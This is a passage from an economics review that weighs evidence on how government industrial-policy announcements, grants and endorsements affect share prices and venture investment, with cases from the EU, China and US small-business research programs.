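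The EU's defense plan of March 4, 2025, first called ReArm Europe and then Readiness 2030, came with funding. It offered governments €150 billion in loans and let them exceed the EU's normal deficit limits to spend more on defense. In *Weapons and wealth*, Comincioli, Donadelli and Rizzati (2025) studied the 13 companies in a broad index of 600 European shares that were also among the world's 100 largest arms producers. They estimated α and β from roughly the year before and added up abnormal returns from ten trading days before the announcement to ten days after. The defense shares' cumulative abnormal return began rising four days before the announcement and passed 8% by the end of the period. Technology companies gained nothing, so investors apparently did not expect the spending to spill over to them.

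The 8% gain looks larger than the response to REPowerEU and lasted at least ten days, but ordinary fluctuations in 13 related shares can add up to several percent over 21 days. A second calculation, which adjusts for company size, debt and profitability, puts the defense companies' advantage at 14.2% on the day of the announcement and only 1.4% ten days later, which is hard to reconcile with a steady climb. On the evening of March 4, the parties negotiating to form Germany's next government also agreed to exempt most defense spending from the country's constitutional debt limit. Germany is one of Europe's largest military spenders, so some of the gain after the announcement was probably a response to that agreement rather than to the EU's plans.

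### Made in China 2025

The Chinese government's Made in China 2025 plan promised subsidies, tax relief and protection from competition to ten mostly high-tech industries. In *Industrial Policy and Asset Prices*, Liu, Megginson and Xia followed 169 listed Chinese companies in those industries from May 2015 to the end of 2018, along with 24 American technology companies that earned at least a fifth of their revenue in China.

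The Chinese companies' shares rose in the first few months and then fell heavily. The researchers found that after the plan these companies did not receive more subsidies or outside financing, and did not increase research spending, capital investment or employment. Their profitability fell. If these findings are right, investors paid for support that never came, and the companies did not expand in anticipation of it.

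The American companies did best over the whole period, but they probably would have looked strong anyway. The sample included only companies that averaged more than $100 million a year in research spending between 2012 and 2018, so companies that thrived after 2015 were more likely to qualify. American technology shares in general also did well in those years.

The Chinese results also have problems. The Chinese stock market crashed in the summer of 2015, and the trade war with the United States began in 2018. The study's event date is May 8, 2015, the date on the official document, but the government did not publish the text until May 19. Any price movement around May 8 would reflect leaks or earlier discussion of the plan, which officials had proposed in October 2014. There is a selection problem here too, because the companies that the plan targeted had outperformed others and received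 more subsidies before the plan existed, according to SCCEI, Stanford University's research center on China's economy.

### City policies and the arrival of suppliers

Chinese cities publish far more industrial policies than the central government, so they give researchers many more cases to study. *Supply Chain Industrial Policy, Local Entry, and Stock Returns* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on three million government documents, narrowed to the 61,736 with "industry" in the title. A language model then identified 15,535 city policies that named a target industry and a specific tool, such as a subsidy. The researchers matched these policies to listed companies whose customers or suppliers belonged to the target industries, and counted new local businesses in a national register of more than 58 million firms.

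They asked whether, when a city supports a listed company's customers and suppliers, more of them open nearby and the company's share price rises. This is close to the chip example in the previous section.

The monthly rate of new firm entry was 0.54 percentage points higher over the following year when all of a company's customer and supplier industries had city support than when none did. In a typical city, that is about 2.7 extra firms a month in each of those industries. A conference poster on the same research gives an estimate about twice as large, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

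Share prices did not rise when cities announced the policies, either in the three days around the announcement or from five days before to 30 days after. The policies also did not predict higher returns over the next two years. Prices rose only after customers and suppliers had arrived. Each month the researchers ranked companies by how quickly their local customers and suppliers had multiplied in the past year. Shares in the top fifth went on to beat those in the bottom fifth by about 0.75% a month, after adjustment for standard risks. Entry within 100 kilometers predicted returns only if the new firms were in the same province, which suggests that local officials help to connect companies with one another. The effect was weaker in industries with many small competitors, probably because competition wiped out the extra profit.

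Investors seem to have waited to see whether anyone came. Waiting is a sensible response to a statement of uncertain value, but the study does not isolate the effect of statements alone, because about three-quarters of the policies included subsidies. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out the selection problem.

### Support that may stop

In *Discounting Chinese Industrial Policy*, Sinclair and Zhang (2024) asked what investors will pay for government support when they cannot tell how long it will last. They collected the 2,663 documents that the State Council, China's cabinet, published between March 2008 and May 2022. They used title keywords such as "decision" and "opinion" to identify 1,574 important ones, of which 314 explicitly supported an industry. The 53 supported industries contained 2,908 of the 4,288 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

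These documents are fairly close to unfunded priority statements. In a talk at Stanford's Hoover Institution, published as *Industrial Policy Uncertainty in China* (2023), Sinclair showed a notice on semiconductors and software. Its funding section tells local governments to support the industry with investment funds, guarantees and bank loans, but gives no amount or end date. The money comes from those governments, so the share prices of supported companies reflect expected local spending as well as the central government's statements.

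An industry that the central government supports in one year has a 36.2% chance of losing that support the next. The State Council stops mentioning the industry without announcing that support has ended, and local officials, who win promotion by carrying out current priorities, turn to other industries.

Prices barely moved when the State Council published a supportive document. Traders in Shenzhen told Sinclair that they ignore single announcements and follow the trend of policy over time. Sinclair and Zhang therefore measured longer-run returns. Each month they formed a portfolio of the smaller companies that had received support in the past year and compared its return with the return predicted by standard risk models. The difference, called alpha, is the long-run counterpart of an abnormal return.

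The portfolio beat the simplest model by 12.0% a year, a model that allows for company size and recent price trends by 6.0%, and a model designed for the Chinese market by 7.2%. The last figure is the most informative because only the Chinese model fully removes the high returns that small Chinese companies tend to earn with or without support. Those returns arise partly because private firms buy small companies as a shortcut to a stock market listing. Under the Chinese model, small companies without support earned no excess return. The main result does not cover large companies, perhaps because most of them can count on official backing anyway.

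Sinclair and Zhang interpret the 7.2% as payment for risk. Investors know that support can vanish, so they pay less for supported shares, and shareholders earn more on average. Shareholders cannot easily spread the risk, because about a third of listed companies have support at any time and Chinese investors face limits on moving money abroad. The portfolio's gains ended in the autumn of 2020, when the government turned against technology companies it had favored, as would be expected if the returns compensate for the risk of a reversal.

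Research on city policies relies on another explanation, that investors may be slow to recognize that support is working, so prices catch up as profits appear. Sinclair and Zhang reply that the documents are public and that traders would quickly remove any predictable gain. But slow learners would also have lost money in 2020, so a single crackdown is not enough evidence to choose between the two explanations. The difference matters to governments because a risk premium permanently raises supported companies' cost of raising money, while slow learning only delays the benefit.

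### Working out the discount

The chance that support will stop lowers its value even if investors do not mind risk. Suppose support is worth 1 a year to a company, starting now, and has a constant chance q of ending each year. With a discount rate of r, its present value is

(1 + r) / (r + q).

With r at 10% and q at 36.2%, the value is 1.1 / 0.462, or about 2.4. If the support were permanent, q would be zero and the value would be 11. The right-hand column below adds 7.2 percentage points to the discount rate as a rough allowance for investors' dislike of the risk.

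| How long support lasts | Value at a 10% discount rate | Value at 17.2% |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 1 |
| Constant 36.2% chance of ending each year | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Exactly ten years | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Forever | 11 | 6.8 |

At this rate of turnover, the support loses far more value because it is likely to be short-lived than because investors demand an extra return for the risk. A factory that needed support worth 5 to be profitable would be a good investment under a ten-year promise but a bad one under a policy that the State Council drops a third of the time.

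Sinclair and Zhang's data show that an industry's chance of keeping support is not constant. If it were, fewer than 2% of industries would keep their support for ten years or more, but 24.5% did, and 34.0% had support for only one year. Some industries are lasting priorities, but nobody can tell which ones on the day of the first announcement.

Suppose the remaining 41.5% of industries keep their support for four years and the long-lived ones for exactly ten. At a 10% discount rate, a first announcement is then worth about 3.4 times one year's support on average. If the government renews the support a year later, the chance that the industry is a lasting priority rises from 24.5% to 37%, and the support still to come is worth about 4.1 times one year's support. This increase may be why the Shenzhen traders wait for renewal. A government with no money to offer may have more effect by repeating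 a priority for several years than by announcing it prominently once.

### From share prices to new investment

When investors bid up existing shares, the company receives no money. It benefits only if it sells new shares at the higher price, or if the higher price makes lenders and managers more confident. A company planning to raise 100 by selling new shares would raise 106 from the same number of shares after a 6% gain. If the gain disappeared before the sale, it would raise only 100. Under Made in China 2025, share prices rose at first, but companies did not invest more.

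Venture capital is a better place to look for new money because it goes directly into start-ups. In *Does Environmental Policy Uncertainty Hinder Investments Towards a Low-Carbon Economy?*, Noailly, Nowzohour and van den Heuvel (2022) tested whether doubts about American environmental policy reduce it. They trained an algorithm on 622 hand-labeled newspaper articles to measure the monthly share of environmental policy news that reported rising uncertainty about future rules. The measure is rough, since only 56% of the articles the algorithm flagged matched the human labels. They then compared this measure with the funding of 35,704 start-ups between 1998 and early 2019.

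When uncertainty rose by one standard deviation, a clean-energy start-up's chance of receiving venture capital in the next quarter fell by 0.24 percentage points, or about 4% of the 6.4% average. Clean-technology start-ups that received funding got about 5% less. Start-ups in other industries became slightly more likely to receive funding, which suggests that some of the money moved to them.

More news about environmental policy was associated with more funding for clean energy, but the gain was smaller than the loss from uncertainty. The study's estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in policy news raised a clean-energy start-up's chance of funding by about 0.13 percentage points. If a government makes a new policy prominent but leaves its future in doubt, the net effect on venture capital could be negative. The uncertainty index is about 21% higher than usual four months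 after a presidential election, when new administrations announce which policies they will undo.

A 2024 study by Noailly and colleagues also found that more policy news was associated with more venture capital. News coverage can rise because the government is doing more or because journalists are paying more attention. To help separate these, the researchers isolated the part of the coverage that moved with the number of enforcement staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, and found that this part was still associated with more funding for clean technology. This is good evidence that venture investors respond to enforcement, but it doesn't establish whether they would respond to coverage of a statement that nobody enforced or funded.

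Policy uncertainty also affects physical projects. Nowzohour and Noailly (2026), in *Environmental policy uncertainty and cleantech FDI*, studied clean-technology projects on new sites in the United States from 2007 to early 2019. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty cancels about 75% of the increase in project numbers that environmental policy would otherwise bring, and about half of the increase in capital spending. Foreign investors reacted more strongly than American ones, and the effects lasted at least two years. The estimates for capital spending were less stable at the level of individual countries and companies.

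Ito, Lim and Zhang (2023), in *Catching the political leader's signal*, built an index of economic policy uncertainty from President Xi Jinping's speeches and reports. When the index was higher, Chinese companies invested less, especially in manufacturing, and state-owned companies reacted less than private ones. But the index peaked in April 2016 and January 2017, possibly because of stock market turmoil, so the speeches may have reflected the same troubles that made companies cautious.

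None of these studies used a random change in policy, and policy uncertainty combines the chance that policy will become stronger with the chance that it will become weaker. Investors in solar power have little to fear from stricter climate rules but a great deal to fear from repeal. In *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firms' and Investors' Behavior*, Basaglia, Berestycki and colleagues built an index for the United States that separates the two. The same distinction would be useful for AI, where investors may expect a government to subsidize the industry, restrict it or do both.

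### The missing event studies of AI strategies

As of December 2026, no researcher appears to have published a careful event study of a national AI strategy. The closest work concerns AI companies' products and news about AI regulation.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) includes an event study of major model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and smaller developers. It compares shares that usually track AI stocks closely with shares that do not. The AI-linked shares did better over the whole period, especially around the releases, though much of their advantage built up gradually between releases. Investors therefore respond to AI news that arrives on a specific date, and the same method could in principle detect a response to a government AI strategy.

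*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses financial news to track attention to AI policy, which peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shares that tended to rise with this attention later earned higher returns. The paper's explanation is that investors want extra return for holding these shares because they lose value when AI policy becomes less clear. This resembles Sinclair and Zhang's account of Chinese industrial policy, but the evidence is less direct. The news topic also covers elections, political activity and online platforms, and attention to policy can increase without policy becoming clearer.

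The effect of an AI strategy would also be hard to detect in an event study, because many AI start-ups have no listed shares and the largest listed companies in the field have many other businesses. If a strategy made $10 billion of future support certain for a company worth $3 trillion, the company's shares should rise by about 0.3%. A stock whose daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5% moves by more than that on most days.

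## Official endorsement of a company, with the money separated out

An AI strategy covers a whole field, so researchers have little to compare it with. When a government picks individual companies, researchers have thousands of cases and can compare the companies it picked with those it passed over. Investors may take the government's choice as information about a firm's quality, an effect economists call certification.

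Governments rarely choose a company without also funding it, through a grant or, as Chinese government venture funds do, by buying its shares. If the company later raises venture capital, investors may have trusted the officials' judgment, or the company may have used the money to build something worth investing in. Small research grants are best for separating these explanations, because the sums are modest, the winners are public and agencies keep records of rejected applicants.

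Most of the evidence comes from the Small Business Innovation Research program, which Congress created in 1982. It requires 11 federal agencies to reserve a share of their outside research spending for small companies. At the Energy Department, a company first competes for a Phase 1 grant of $150,000, meant to fund about nine months of work showing that its technology is feasible. A winner can then compete for a Phase 2 grant of $1 million. The government takes no shares in the company and does not require private investors to contribute.

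### Comparing near-winners with near-losers

The selection problem arises here too, because companies that win grants may be better than those that don't. A regression discontinuity design addresses this by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a grant. Suppose officials rank ten applicants and the budget covers two. The second and third are probably about equally good, but only the second gets a grant. Luck may decide which of them does better afterward, but over hundreds of competitions it averages out, and the remaining difference is the effect of the grant on companies near the cutoff.

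The method fails if officials can rank a favored applicant just high enough to win a grant. At the Energy Department, three outside experts review each application, and program officials then rank the applicants. A separate office decides how many grants to award, and the program officials don't know that number when they do the ranking.

Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, obtained the department's confidential rankings from 1995 onward by working there as an unpaid employee. The average competition had about ten applicants and awarded 1.7 grants. Companies ranked just above and just below the cutoff for a grant had similar records of venture capital and patents before they applied, which supports comparing the two groups.

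The department publishes the winners' names but keeps the losers' names and the rankings secret, so investors can't tell that the last winner and the first loser are equally good. An investor who trusts the department's judgment will treat the last winner like any other winner. The difference between companies just above and just below the cutoff therefore combines the effect of the endorsement with the effect of the cash, and separating them takes further tests.

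### Energy Department grants

A Phase 1 grant raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from about 10% to 19%. Howell's estimates of the increase ranged from 7.3 to 11.9 percentage points, depending on how many ranks she included on each side of the award cutoff. More than half of the effect came within a year.

Winners might have taken this money from losers. If so, the funding gap between them should have been larger when they were in the same city, because venture capital funds tend to invest near their offices. It was slightly larger, but the difference was not statistically significant. Howell could not test whether the money came from companies that never applied, so the doubling does not show that total investment in clean energy rose.

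Howell's main test of certification was whether higher-ranked companies did better than lower-ranked ones among the winners and among the losers, as they should have if officials could recognize promising companies. She found no such pattern. In competitions with one grant, there was a large gap between the companies ranked first and second. In competitions with two, the first and second did equally well, and the gap was between the second and third. The ranking contained no useful information for investors, so a rational investor should have ignored the award.

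This test has two weaknesses. Howell acknowledges that the results would have been the same if investors had wrongly trusted the department. Also, the rankings include only applicants that officials considered fundable. Investors learn from a grant that a company passed this screening, but they never learn that the losers in the rankings passed it too. The screening could therefore be informative even if the order of the ranking is not.

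Phase 2 provides a second test. If certification attracts investors, winning over the officials a second time should have made companies still more attractive. Phase 2 grants had no measurable effect on venture capital, although the estimates were imprecise. This also counts against the idea that any extra cash attracts investors, because a Phase 2 grant is more than six times as large as a Phase 1 grant. But many of the most attractive companies had already left the program. About 37% of Phase 1 winners did not apply for Phase 2, and 19% of these received venture capital within two years of their first grant, compared with 8% to 9% of those that applied.

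Howell also interviewed about thirty investors, and nearly all said they learned little from the grants, known as SBIRs. "SBIRs have no signal value," said Matthew Nordan, then at the venture capital firm Venrock. A few others saw a small positive signal. Investors may not notice everything that influences them, so the interviews are weaker evidence than the rankings.

Howell concluded that the grants work by paying for prototypes, which let investors see whether a technology performs as promised. Phase 1 winners produced nearly three times as many patents as losers over the next three years, though the estimate fell to about 1.6 times when she removed the control variables. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), the final version of the study, says certification "likely does not explain the grant effect". The evidence supports that conclusion but does not prove it.

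### Studies that credit the endorsement

Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, had reached a different conclusion about the same program. Companies with awards grew faster over a decade than similar companies without them and were more likely to attract venture capital. Companies with several awards did no better than companies with one. This suggested to Lerner that awards had certified quality, because more money should help more, while one endorsement may be enough. But the result also fits Howell's explanation, because a company needs to prove only once that its technology works.

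Islam, Fremeth and Marcus, in *Signaling by Early Stage Startups*, compared American clean-energy start-ups that won government research grants between 2005 and 2011 with similar start-ups that did not. Winners were 12% more likely to get venture capital afterward. The effect was strongest in the six months after the grant and among start-ups with few patents. The researchers concluded that a grant can substitute for a patent record.

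Their example is Alphabet Energy, a San Francisco company developing technology to recover waste heat. It won a $150,000 Energy Department grant and raised $1 million from Claremont Creek Ventures three months later. Oscilla Power, a wave-energy company in Howell's study, similarly won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million that November. Oscilla's chief executive credited the engineering work that the grant paid for and thought the endorsement had no value. The timing in these cases cannot show whether the endorsement or the funded work attracted investors.

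The speed of the effect is the best argument for certification, because six months is less time than the department allows for Phase 1 work. However, a start-up about to raise money has reasons to seek grants at the same time, and Alphabet was already known to venture investors. The stronger effect among start-ups with few patents is also ambiguous. Investors know less about these companies, so an endorsement should influence investors more, but so should a working prototype.

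Galope (2016), in *A Different Certification Effect of the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Program*, compared award winners with similar start-ups. The awards had no significant effect on winners' ability to attract outside investment, but they did make the companies more innovative.

### Why the answers differ

Lerner, Islam and colleagues, and Galope all matched winners with companies that had similar recorded characteristics. Matching can't account for anything the records leave out, such as how capable or ambitious the founders are. In an invented example, strong teams raise venture capital 20% of the time and weak teams 5% of the time, and the grant has no effect. Strong teams apply for grants more often, so they make up 80% of the winners but only 40% of the matched companies. As a result, 17% of the winners and 11% of the matched companies raise venture capital. A researcher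 could easily attribute this gap of six percentage points to the government's endorsement.

Howell's comparison avoids this problem because the losers also applied. But it measures the effect only on companies near the award cutoff at one department. A grant could be a stronger endorsement in a more selective program. In 2009 ARPA-E, an Energy Department agency for high-risk research, received 3,700 applications for its first 37 grants.

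Galope's result shows that matching does not always favor certification, so the choice of companies must matter too. Islam and colleagues studied a single industry in which start-ups were seeking venture capital, while Galope used a general survey of new American businesses. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) found that companies backed by these grants pursue very different strategies from those backed by venture capital. A sample with many companies that never wanted venture capital could hide an effect on the few that did.

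The number of earlier awards also affects the result. Santoleri and other European researchers cite a possible reason from Lanahan and Armanios (2018). Certification may help a company at first, but repeated certifications are redundant and may even harm it. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her work for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell says the awards seem to displace private investment at larger companies that win many of them. Some companies depend on government research contracts, and an investor may reasonably see a tenth award as a sign that the company has no customers.

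Renewing a policy has more effect than giving a company a second award, because renewal suggests that support will last, while the first award has already largely shown the company's quality.

### A certificate without a grant

A European program offers a much cleaner test because it gave some companies an official endorsement but no money. Between 2014 and 2020, the EU's SME Instrument funded research and development at small and medium-sized companies. Four independent experts scored each proposal out of 15, and proposals scoring at least 12 were eligible for a grant. When the money ran out, the remaining eligible companies received a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, meant to help them find other funding.

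Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, studied the 176 competitions held from 2014 to 2017, which drew 14,904 applications and awarded 719 grants averaging €1.6 million. Companies just above the cutoff for a grant were 7 to 11.7 percentage points more likely to receive private equity investment than those just below it. This was a large effect, since only about 4% of all applicants received any such investment.

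The researchers then compared companies just above and just below the cutoff for the Seal. Those that had just qualified attracted no more private equity than those that had just missed out, and did no better on patents, investment or survival. Their revenue was higher in one version of the calculation, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed the range of ranks they compared. Grant winners still did much better than companies with only a Seal.

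The Seal is the nearest equivalent, for individual companies, to an unfunded priority statement, and it had no detectable effect. It may simply have been a weak signal. About 36% of applicants in the average competition received one, so it was not very selective. Investors could also tell from it that the company had missed a grant. Some companies had several Seals, but the researchers found no clear benefit even among first-time recipients. They judged it unlikely that investors had never heard of the Seal.

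The test has a short follow-up period because the private equity data end in March 2019. It could have missed a slow effect on reputation, although the same period was long enough to reveal a large effect from the grants.

### The Air Force's open topics

The US Air Force's version of the small business program shows that the kind of endorsement can matter more than the amount of money. The Air Force traditionally invited companies to solve problems it had specified in detail, such as developing a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open topics, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. It scored both kinds of proposal through the same process, with some of the same evaluators.

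Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared winners and losers near the award cutoff in each kind of competition. Their main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the small business program.

| | Topics the Air Force specified | Open topics |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the first award | $150,000 | $50,000 |
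| Length of the first project | 9 months | 3 months |
| Applicants that already had venture capital | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Effect on later venture capital | No positive effect | Up 12 percentage points |
| Effect on later defense contracts outside the program | No positive effect | Up 11.4 percentage points |
| Effect on the chance of a patent | No positive effect | Up 8.9 percentage points |
| Effect on winning further small business awards | Positive | None |

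The 12-point increase is uncertain. A 2022 draft of the study, which also included previous winners, estimated it at 5.2 points. In both versions, open awards attracted venture capital and conventional awards did not. The draft also found almost no effect of conventional awards between 2003 and 2019, so the open topics did not simply draw investors away from them.

Open topics attracted a different kind of company, often from places such as Silicon Valley where venture capital is plentiful. This does not seem to fully explain the positive effects of open awards, which appeared even among companies that had earlier applied for conventional ones. The results also did not depend on the youngest or smallest companies.

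The prototype explanation fits these awards poorly, because an open award paid $50,000 for three months of work and a written report, and a company can't build much with that. Howell and colleagues think a successful project gave start-ups evidence to show venture investors that a large defense customer was interested. The company had to show that its product was feasible, working with an Air Force partner who might buy it. An investor could learn something about future sales from this, even if the officials had no special ability to judge technology.

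The money that might follow is part of this signal. A winner could compete for a Phase 2 award of $300,000 to $2 million, and in later rounds the Air Force offered to match funding that companies raised elsewhere. The Defense Department is also by far the largest buyer of military technology in the United States. An open award therefore came with a believable prospect of much larger payments, and the Seal of Excellence offered nothing comparable.

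### From a company to a field

A priority statement names a field, so it gives investors less information about any one company than a grant or a Seal does, but it may give them more about demand. In a simple example, a start-up needs an investment of 5 and will be worth 50 if its technology works and a large customer buys the product, each of which has a 30% chance. Half of all prototypes succeed, and a successful one raises the chance that the technology works to 60%.

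| What the investor learns | Chance the technology works | Chance of a customer | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 30% | 30% | −0.5 |
| The prototype succeeded | 60% | 30% | +4 |
| The prototype failed | 0% | 30% | −5 |
| The government is more likely to buy | 30% | 35% | +0.25 |

Investors can learn from a prototype which company to back. News about demand makes every company in the field slightly more attractive, including those whose technology will fail. As in the chip example, this news changes decisions only about companies already close to being worth backing, and only if investors believe the government will buy.

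That belief is easier to justify when the speaker is a major customer. An air force that names drones as a priority is describing its own future purchases. When a science ministry names AI as a priority, most of the buyers will be private companies whose plans the ministry does not control.

The Air Force was also a customer in its conventional topics, each of which officially described something it wanted. Winners received three times as much money as in an open topic, but they attracted no extra venture capital. Perhaps the needs were too narrow to support a large business, since few buyers outside the military want a substitute for silver paint on aircraft. A national priority such as AI is far broader, so this result may not apply to it.

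The Air Force study also can't measure the value of working in a field that the government has named. Its regression discontinuity separates the value of being chosen from the quality of the company by comparing winners and losers near the cutoff, but all of them had responded to the same announcement. If the announcement made investors more interested in every company working on the problem, the comparison would miss that effect.

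## Central statements that local governments pay for: China

China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan is the best-known case of a central government naming a whole field as a priority and leaving most of the spending to others. The State Council released it on July 20, 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed to make China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. It called for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) in 2030.

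The plan has a chapter on resources but no budget. The State Council told officials to make full use of existing funds and to steer private capital toward AI. It also promised tax incentives for small AI companies and yearly checks on progress. This comes close to an unfunded priority statement, but in February 2017 the central government had already added AI to its list of science megaprojects, a status that brings substantial funding, as Ding noted in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018).

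### From a wish list to local spending

Beijing planned its high-speed railways centrally and spent about $360 billion on them in a decade. AI policy works differently, according to Matt Sheehan's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018), which describes the plan as a "wish list".

The headline goals take up about 530 words in English and are too abstract for a mayor to act on. The list of tasks that follows runs to about 6,700 words and names hundreds of things the government wants developed, including smart fisheries, parcel-sorting systems and brain-inspired chips. Local officials pick items that their area could plausibly deliver. They have a strong reason to do so because the Communist Party decides their promotions and the State Council's backing made AI a good way to stand out. Sheehan inferred this motive because the Party does not publish its promotion criteria.

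Local officials then spend money on AI. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved in. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people on security cameras. This spending gives private companies customers, grants or shareholders. An investor who backs one of these companies may be responding to the police contract without having read the central plan.

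Sheehan expected the approach to waste tens of billions of dollars, and thought it better suited to spreading proven technology than to producing breakthroughs. Parts of the program were more centrally directed, notably the effort to build Chinese AI chips. Sheehan's account appeared only seven months after the plan and relies on examples. They are good evidence that local governments were spending on things the State Council had named, but they don't show whether those governments would have spent the money anyway. The order of events helps answer that question.

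### What was under way before July 2017

Ding reports that more Chinese AI companies started up, and more money went into them, between 2014 and 2016 than in all earlier years combined. Central agencies published a three-year AI plan in 2016. Investors also saw DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March of that year, a win that two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called a "Sputnik moment".

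Local governments also moved early. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council released its plan. According to Zeng's *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), 14 provinces published 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, and all 14 issued new ones after the national plan. Zeng thinks some of the new plans were old ones under a new name, which helped provinces win central support for what they were already doing. On this reading, the central government adopted a local policy and then appeared to have started it.

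Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Officials in Tianjin may have known that a national plan was coming, since drafting such documents usually involves many agencies and takes months. The provincial count also depends on what qualifies as an AI plan. One of Zeng's examples, from Guangdong, is a program for "intelligent manufacturing", which only partly overlaps with the national plan. The surge in start-up funding is much stronger evidence because it began three years earlier.

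After July 2017, provinces competed to announce large AI targets. Eleven set 2020 targets for the size of their core AI industry, totaling 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target of 150 billion. Shanghai's 100 billion and Sichuan's 50 billion alone added up to the national target. One widely cited report put the size of China's core AI industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019.

Companies adapted too. Zeng cites a Deloitte report according to which "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake, and some of them used the label to obtain subsidies. This range is an impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that relabeling was common in the years after the plan. Relabeling can make a priority statement look effective when nobody has changed what they do.

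Investment in Chinese AI companies then fell from 148.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 96.7 billion in 2019, the first decline after 18 years of growth. A before-and-after study of the plan would have missed this one-third drop if its data ended at the 2018 peak.

The decline does not show that the plan failed. In 2018 the government restricted the lending that many state-backed venture funds had relied on, and the trade war with the United States began. Investors had also become stricter about which AI start-ups they considered viable, according to *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025). But making AI a national priority, even with eager local backing, was not enough to sustain private investment once credit tightened and expectations fell.

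It is fair to credit the plan with a new round of provincial plans and targets, and probably with shifting some local money to AI from other industries. It also gave the Ministry of Science and Technology an office to oversee AI policy, after four central agencies had competed for control. The plan cannot explain the start of the boom. How much it added is unknown, because every province learned of it at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

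### How priorities travel from Beijing to the cities

*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) provides a larger body of evidence, covering all industries. Fang, Li and Lu used language models to read 3 million documents that Chinese governments issued between 2000 and 2022, and classified about 770,000 of them as industrial policies. They left out documents that expressed only a general aspiration, so their results do not measure the effect of words alone. The data do show which governments name an industry, which follow and which pay.

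Subsidies appear in 25% of central government policies and 48% of city policies, compared with 41% overall. Among central policies, 28% mention funding to carry them out, compared with 50% of city policies. This fits Sheehan's account, in which Beijing names the technologies and local governments provide much of the money.

The other 59% of policies are not all unfunded statements, so it would be a mistake to count them all as pure signaling. A policy without a subsidy may still offer tax relief, cheap land, easier loans, government purchases or investment from a state fund, all of which cost the public money or put it at risk. In addition, about 29% of all policies regulate an industry, for example through safety rules, and another 1.5% aim to restrain one.

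Cities tend to support the industries that higher levels of government have named, usually in the same year. The link is strongest between adjacent levels, from Beijing to the provinces and from the provinces to their cities. The direct link from Beijing to the cities was mostly too weak to detect before 2013, when the central government began to tighten its control. It has been clearly positive since. A city and its province may also name the same industry because both have noticed the same technology.

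Promotion seems to matter, as Sheehan supposed. Cities follow the choices of higher governments more closely in provinces with many cities, where more mayors compete for the same jobs, and less closely when their leaders have personal ties to provincial officials. A new mayor or party secretary tends to drop some of the predecessor's industries and move closer to those choices. Only 18% of city policies explicitly make results part of officials' performance reviews, so much of this pressure must be informal.

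Richer cities follow higher levels of government less closely and use expensive policy tools more. The cities that follow a central priority most closely are therefore often those with the least money to fund it, and they rely more on cheap land.

### What the local support achieves

Fang and colleagues found that companies in a supported industry got 6% more in subsidies on average and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have long-term debt. When they followed the same companies over time, the gains were 1.8% and 1.1 points, so much of the average gain comes from changes in which companies make up the industry.

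More new companies enter supported industries after a policy, but entry also rises in the year before it. Founders may have heard that support was coming, or officials may have picked an industry that was already growing quickly. Fang and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations, and call their findings "only descriptive". Productivity also improves about a year after a supportive policy, but the gain soon fades.

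The results vary a good deal by policy tool:

| Tool | Entry of new companies | Productivity a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | Among the largest increases | Higher |
| Cheap land | Among the largest increases | No clear link |
| Hiring and training support | Among the largest increases | Lower |
| Easier credit | Small increase | Higher |
| Industrial funds | Small increase | No clear link |
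| Support for research and new technology | No effect | Largest increase |
| State purchase of shares | No effect | Higher |
| Government purchases of products | Decrease | No clear link |
| Trade protection | Decrease | Higher |

Except for subsidies, the tools that attract the most companies do little for productivity. Part of the gain from subsidies is an accounting effect, because the researchers calculated productivity from revenue that included the subsidies.

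Cities that support an industry after many others have done so benefit less. They attract smaller companies and are less likely to choose industries in which they already have an advantage. A central list that leads hundreds of cities to support the same few industries may therefore produce a large response, but with smaller benefits as more cities join.

### Guidance funds

Local governments can also use government guidance funds, which combine public money with private venture capital, to try to draw private investment into industries that officials favor. China's planning ministry introduced the term in 2005. By 2021 the country had 1,849 such funds, which together aimed to raise 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion), according to Wei, Ang and Jia in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*.

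Governments created more than 400 of these funds in 2016, the highest number in any year. When the State Council named AI a priority in 2017, the main vehicle for local venture money already existed, and its growth was about to slow.

The targets are a poor guide to how much money the funds raise or invest. By 2021, only 26% of the funds had met their fundraising targets, and 61% were still raising money. Only 34% had made an investment. An earlier count put the total raised by 2019 at about 4 trillion yuan, out of a target of about 10 trillion. Private money made up only 15% of the capital in the 235 funds that national auditors examined in 2016.

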